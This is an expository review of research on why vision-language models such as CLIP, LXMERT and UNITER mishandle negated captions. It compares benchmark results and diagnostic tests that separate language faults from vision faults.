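CLIPGlasses scored 96.6 per cent on CC-Neg, where the same shortcut is available, and kept almost all of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary image classification. On NegBench's multiple-choice questions about COCO photos, it scored between 34.5 and 35.9 per cent, below the 39.2 per cent that Alhamoud and colleagues measured for the original CLIP. The two groups' scores for NegCLIP also differ (10.2 and 28.6 per cent), so they may have used different set-ups. Even so, there is no good evidence yet that the module helps with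 these harder questions.

If λ is the same for every image, subtracting the two scores in its formula gives the same ranking as comparing each image with one new vector, **t**<sub>caption</sub> − λ**t**<sub>excluded</sub>, which a text encoder could in principle produce itself. A single caption vector could therefore express an exclusion like "no cars", provided that the text encoder produces a suitable vector and the image encoder represents whether cars are present.

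## Telling a language error from a vision error in multimodal models

If a model is given a photograph of a dog and accepts the caption "There is no dog", it may have missed the dog, or it may have treated "no dog" as "dog". The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Text-only models also fail on negation, so we shouldn't assume the error comes from vision, but their failures don't prove that it comes from language. Finding the cause takes further tests with the same photograph and caption.

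### Four possible faults

The image encoder may fail to detect the dog, perhaps because it is small or partly hidden. The text encoder may fail to encode "no", so that the caption's vector hardly differs from that of "There is a dog". Both encoders may work while the step that combines their outputs goes wrong, for example by giving a high score to any match on "dog". The test may also reward a shortcut, such as accepting every caption, in which case the answer depends on neither the dog nor "no".

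Three more inputs help distinguish these faults. The table shows how each fault should affect a model that accepts or rejects one caption at a time. In the third column, the sentence "A dog is asleep on the sofa" replaces the photograph.

| Fault | "There is a dog", same photo | "There is no dog", written description | "There is no dog", photo without a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog not detected | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects (right) | Accepts (right) |
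| "No" lost in the text encoder | Accepts (right) | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) |
| Text and image combined badly | Usually accepts (right) | Rejects (right) | Often rejects (wrong) |
| Shortcut of accepting everything | Accepts (right) | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (right) |

The predictions for bad combination are the least certain, because two sources of information can interfere in many ways. Faults can also occur together. The written description is an easier input than the photograph because it names the dog. CLIP also isn't designed to take a description in place of a photograph. A researcher could compare the description's vector with the caption's, but CLIP wasn't trained to compare two texts, so a poor result would be hard to interpret.

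Other shortcuts would produce other error patterns, and some come from a test's choice of answer options. In two-thirds of NegBench's multiple-choice questions, no affirmative option is correct. Alhamoud and colleagues think this pushes a model that ignores "not" towards captions that negate something visible in the image. CLIP's score of 3 per cent on negated answers therefore partly reflects which wrong options the test includes.

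### The argument against blaming vision

Text-only models often give the same answer with and without "not", and poor vision can't have caused those errors because these models process no images. Multimodal models process text with similar networks. If these premises are true, a multimodal model with perfect vision could still accept "There is no dog" for a photograph of a dog, so the error by itself is not evidence of poor vision.

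The premise about text-only failures is well supported, although the failures depend on the task. BERT does badly on isolated facts, while RoBERTa-large can often use an exclusion stated in the context. The premise about images is true by definition.

The similarity between a multimodal model's language part and the text-only models varies most from model to model. Many recent generative models that accept images consist of an image encoder, a full language model and a small network that connects the two, so their language part is the kind of model that fails on negation in text alone. Older models such as LXMERT and UNITER join image features to a BERT-style encoder. CLIP's text encoder is less similar to the text-only models.

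We can conclude only that language could have caused the error. This makes it hasty to blame poor vision, but it does not show that poor language was the cause.

### Objections to blaming language instead

CLIP's text encoder learned by matching captions to images, whereas BERT learned by predicting hidden words. Quantmeyer and colleagues cite evidence that this difference in training produces different vectors even when the architectures are similar. BERT's failures on cloze tests therefore don't show how CLIP processes "no".

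Pretraining on text may even help. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a decoder to reconstruct each caption, without images, from the single vector the text encoder produced for it. They compared the smallest version of CLIP with a version whose text encoder had started from RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of captions that the decoder reconstructed exactly.

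| Type of caption | CLIP | CLIP with RoBERTa text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| a cat that is not orange | 18.0 | 43.8 |
| a cat that is not on the left | 7.4 | 50.4 |
| a cat that is not yawning | 6.8 | 58.4 |

RoBERTa is unreliable on negated facts, yet the text encoder built from it preserved these captions much better than CLIP's did. Exact reconstruction requires every word, so a failure doesn't prove that "not" was the word lost. CLIP also did poorly on the affirmative versions, scoring between 15.4 and 38.2 per cent. But the RoBERTa version's average advantage was larger on negated captions (29 points) than on affirmative ones (about 16). The two models may also have been trained on different captions. Kamath and colleagues' separate test with images had no negated captions, so it is unknown whether the better text vectors would help match negated captions to images.

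A text-only failure also shows only a possible cause of a multimodal error. Suppose a model makes errors on 30 of 100 written descriptions and on 30 of the 100 matching photographs. If it fails on the same 30 items both times, the errors probably have a common cause. If the errors are unrelated, it will fail on only about nine items both times. The average scores are identical either way, so researchers need to compare results item by item.

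Finally, combining text with images can create errors that don't occur with either alone. *Learning to Detect Cross-Modal Negation* (2026) tested how well a model with 3 billion parameters labelled negation in tweets with videos. It compared the model's labels with those of two people using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Given only the text, the model reached 0.53 with one person and 0.47 with the other. When it also received the videos, agreement fell to 0.07 and about 0. A larger model with a revised prompt reached only 0.19 and 0.24 with the videos.

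The text-only result shows that the smaller model could recognise negation in language, so something else must explain its failure with the videos. The model may combine text and video badly, or labelling a tweet together with its video may be a harder task. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only two human annotators.

### Negated sentences about pairs of photographs

Dobreva and Keller (2021), in *Investigating Negation in Pre-trained Vision-and-language Models*, fine-tuned and tested LXMERT and UNITER on NLVR2, a task in which a model takes two photographs and a sentence about them and classifies the sentence as true or false. LXMERT first encodes text and images separately and then joins the outputs, while UNITER processes words and image features together from the start. Dobreva and Keller used two versions of UNITER, one that encodes the two photographs separately and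 one that encodes them together.

They wrote 441 negated versions of 400 sentences and left the photographs unchanged. For example, "The left image contains exactly two dogs" became "The left image does not contain exactly two dogs". They kept only negations that reversed the correct answer, so the same visual information is enough to judge both sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns split the negated sentences by whether the model had judged the original correctly.

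| Model | Original | Negated | Negated, original right | Negated, original wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 73.5 | 37.0 | 27.4 | 63.8 |
| UNITER, photos separate | 76.5 | 45.4 | 40.5 | 60.2 |
| UNITER, photos together | 71.5 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 79.4 |

A model that ignored every negation would score 0 per cent on negated sentences whose originals it had judged correctly and 100 per cent on those whose originals it had judged wrongly. The scores imply that the models gave the same answer to both sentences in about 60 to 73 per cent of pairs.

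Poor vision is unlikely to explain most of the errors on negated sentences where the model had judged the original correctly, because the photographs were the same. Some of those correct judgements were probably lucky guesses, since there were only two possible answers. But guessing on the negated sentences would give a score of about 50 per cent, and the models scored between 27 and 41 per cent.

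The models did especially badly when the negation covered the whole sentence, as in "It is not true that there are sled dogs moving toward the camera". When the two versions of UNITER had judged the original sentence correctly, they judged this kind of negated version correctly only about 9 per cent of the time. NLVR2 contains no sentences with this opening, and Dobreva and Keller suggest that the models may ignore unfamiliar phrases. That would be a language error, but a narrower one than a general failure to process "not".

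In NLVR2's original test set, accuracy was only 3 to 7 points lower on sentences with a negation than on the rest. The negations Dobreva and Keller added may therefore exaggerate how often the models fail on more typical sentences. But the two groups of sentences in the original test set also differ in length and difficulty, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the models used the negation.

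Dobreva and Keller didn't test the models on written descriptions. Their results make a simple detection failure unlikely for many items, but can't distinguish a fault in processing the text from a fault in combining it with the images.

### VALSE and its text-only baselines

VALSE, the benchmark that Quantmeyer and colleagues used to study CLIP, includes a comparison with models given no images. Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) built its existence task from questions about how many of something a photograph shows. If the answer was zero, the correct caption became "There are no animals shown" and the false one "There are animals shown". If the answer was one or more, the affirmative caption was correct. They kept the 505 of 534 items for which at least two of three annotators picked the intended caption.

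The table shows how often each model chose the correct caption. For the text-only models GPT-1 and GPT-2, the researchers counted the caption that was more predictable under the model as its choice.

| Model | Uses the image | Correct caption preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | No | 61.8 |
| GPT-2 | No | 58.0 |
| VisualBERT | Yes | 39.7 |
| ViLBERT | Yes | 65.5 |
| CLIP | Yes | 66.9 |
| LXMERT | Yes | 78.6 |
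| ViLBERT 12-in-1 | Yes | 95.6 |

CLIP beat GPT-1 by only about 26 of 505 items. GPT-1's score of 61.8 per cent is too high to be luck, although Parcalabescu and colleagues describe most of the text-only results on VALSE as close to random. Half of the correct captions contain "no", so always choosing or always avoiding "no" would score 50 per cent. GPT-1 must have benefited from other words, perhaps because some objects are more likely than others to be absent when someone asks how many there are. A score in the sixties is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared the caption with the photograph.

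ViLBERT 12-in-1, a version of ViLBERT trained further on 12 tasks, shows that a BERT-style model with image features can do this task almost perfectly. We can't tell from this result whether ViLBERT's original weakness was in language, vision or their combination, because the further training changed too much at once.

The scoring method also matters. LXMERT preferred the correct caption in 78.6 per cent of pairs, but was right only 55.8 per cent of the time when it had to accept or reject each caption separately. The second test is closer to the dog example, in which the model accepts a single caption. VisualBERT may have scored below chance because of the test format. During pretraining, it judged whether a second sentence fitted an image that already had a correct caption, and Parcalabescu and colleagues suspect that two nearly identical sentences misled it.

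Quantmeyer and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.32 on VALSE between object size and CLIP's margin in favour of the correct caption. Their figure of 85 per cent accuracy on larger objects covers only photographs that show the object, and excludes the 43 per cent with the smallest objects. The affirmative caption is always correct for these photographs, so a model biased towards affirmative captions would do well. The figure shows that visibility matters, but not that CLIP handles "no" well when the object is visible.

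CLIP's margins also tended to be smaller for longer captions, whose affirmative and negated versions have more similar vectors. An error on VALSE can therefore come from a small object, a long caption or a failure to take "no" into account. Almost all the captions follow the pattern "There are no ...", so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model understands "without" or "not wearing".

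### Text and image questions for the same models

Comparing text and image questions within one model avoids assuming that CLIP resembles BERT. Yoon and colleagues also tested six of the models on two sets of questions about images. GQA has questions about photographs, such as "What is not the color of the clean shirt?", and PTR has questions about objects and their parts. For each model, the table compares the percentage of answers that changed after negation in these two sets with the average for the four text sets.

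| Model | Text average | GQA | PTR | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 39.1 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 45.5 | 58.3 | 44.4 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 48.9 | 55.2 | 66.2 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.4 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.8 | 73.7 | 68.6 | 71.2 |

When questions were negated, the models changed their answers to about 48 per cent of text questions and 59 per cent of image questions on average. No model did worse on images overall, although the smallest Gemma did no better. If a model correctly calls a shirt blue, but also answers "blue" when asked what colour the shirt is not, it has evidently recognised the colour. The same models often make this kind of error without an image, so a language fault that affects both text and image questions is a plausible explanation.

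The comparison doesn't show that vision errors are rare. Yoon and colleagues counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly, which removes most cases in which it misread the image. Across all six sets, the models answered only 33 to 54 per cent of the original questions correctly, so the test leaves out much of the data. The answers to image questions may also have been easier to change for reasons unrelated to vision. A question that asks for a colour other than blue has many familiar answers, while the text questions often ask for a person's name.

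Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B only on text questions, and its average score on five other test sets, two of which involve images, rose to 85.0 per cent. If the five sets count equally, perfect scores on the three text sets would have raised the average to only about 81 per cent without any improvement on the image sets. Training on text therefore probably improved the answers about images too, as we would expect if the fault lay in the language model.

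*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also kept the images fixed while negating the questions. It tested 20 models on 7,379 two-choice questions, such as "Who did not write this book?", in which the negation swapped the right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 percentage points. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2 to 72.7 per cent. If the model's use of the negation is independent of its ability to answer the original question, these scores imply that it took the negation into account about 77 per cent of the time. Because the images didn't change, vision is an unlikely cause of the fall, but without a text-only version, the experiment can't distinguish a fault in processing language from a fault in combining language with the image.

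### Checking what the image vectors contain

Before blaming the text encoder for the dog error, a researcher should check that the image vector encodes whether a dog is present. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for many kinds of object in COCO photos. Given a caption such as "a dog", CLIP scored a photo with the object above one without it in 88 per cent of comparisons. But it ranked the photos almost the same way for "no dog" as for "a dog", with an average correlation of 0.94 across objects. With the negated caption, a photo without the object scored higher in only 11.2 per cent of comparisons, about what we would expect if CLIP ignored the "no".

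The researchers then used the affirmative caption to estimate the probability *p* that the object was present, and ranked photos by 1 − *p*. The photo without the object ranked higher in 88.7 per cent of comparisons. This shows that the image vectors usually contain the information needed to apply the negation, but not that CLIP understands "no", because the calculation only reverses CLIP's detection score. In about one comparison in nine, the vectors don't contain that information, so poor vision could still be the cause of any particular error.

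NegationCLIP, which chose the right caption in 80 per cent of VALSE items, scored only 19.0 per cent on Alshehri and colleagues' test. These results are compatible because VALSE compares two captions for one image, while the other test compares two images for one caption. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Photo | "a dog" | "no dog" |
|---|---|---|
| With a dog | 26 | 24 |
| Without a dog | 18 | 19 |

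The model picks the right caption for both photos, but in a search for "no dog", it scores the photo with a dog higher (24) than the one without (19). A researcher who used only one of these tests could conclude that the model handles "no" or that it ignores it, depending on the test.

Alshehri and colleagues also split the vector for each negated caption into a part that matches the affirmative caption and a remainder. The whole vector ranked photos correctly in about 12 per cent of comparisons, but the remainder alone did so in 68 per cent. The text encoder had kept some information about "no", but the evidence for "dog" in the rest of the vector outweighed it.

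They blame how the similarity score adds up evidence, not what the encoders represent. That is reasonable, but CLIP's score is a fixed calculation, and a text encoder that produced a better vector for "no dog" could pass the same test. In CLIP, it is therefore partly a choice of description whether to blame the text encoder or the score. The evidence against poor vision as the main cause is much clearer.

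Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Know-Thy-Not* that CLIP's training does little to push the text encoder to produce such a vector. The photos that match "a cat without a dog" contain no dogs, so a caption vector that is neutral about dogs matches them as well as one that penalises dogs. Their proof uses a simplified model in which every object has its own independent direction, and it covers only the part of training that brings matching images and captions together. The proof identifies a weakness in that training signal, but doesn't prove that a single vector cannot express an exclusion.

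Their own method uses grammar software to find the excluded object, removes that object from the caption's vector, and lowers the score of images that appear to contain it. They tested it on sets of photos in which some showed both the wanted and the excluded object. Mean average precision, which measures how highly the right photos rank, was 63.2 for CLIP, 73.2 when only the caption's vector was changed, and 82.8 with the full method. The gain from 73.2 to 82.8 came from information already in the image vectors, while the grammar software interpreted "no".

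### Replacing or patching one part

Replacing one encoder and nothing else is a more direct test of where a fault lies. When Park and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a text encoder with extra training on negation, the model left out the unwanted element more often, so the original text encoder had caused some of the errors. A replacement encoder has to produce vectors that the rest of the system can use, or the test will create new errors. An improvement doesn't prove that the original encoder had lost the negation, because a stronger signal can make up for a weakness later in the system.

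Patching internal vectors, as Quantmeyer and colleagues did in CLIP's text encoder, can further narrow down where an error arises. Dobreva and Keller tried a version of this on UNITER, replacing individual numbers in the vector at the opening marker with their values from the negated sentence. The effects were close to zero in the early layers and larger in the later ones, but they were small overall and didn't correspond well to accuracy. UNITER also mixes words and image features from its first layer, so the depth at which negation has an effect doesn't show whether a fault comes from language or vision.

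LXMERT would suit this test better because its text encoder finishes before the model combines text with image information. Suppose it wrongly accepts "There is no dog" for a photograph of a dog but correctly rejects "There are zero dogs". After adjusting the captions to have the same number of tokens, a researcher could copy the text encoder's output from the successful run into the failed one. If the model then rejected the caption, the failure would depend on how the text encoder had represented "no". If the model still accepted the caption after all of the output was replaced, the researcher should first suspect an error in the patching, because the later layers would have received the same text and image vectors as in the successful run. Copying one layer or one token at a time would then show where the difference between "no" and "zero" begins to affect the model's answer.
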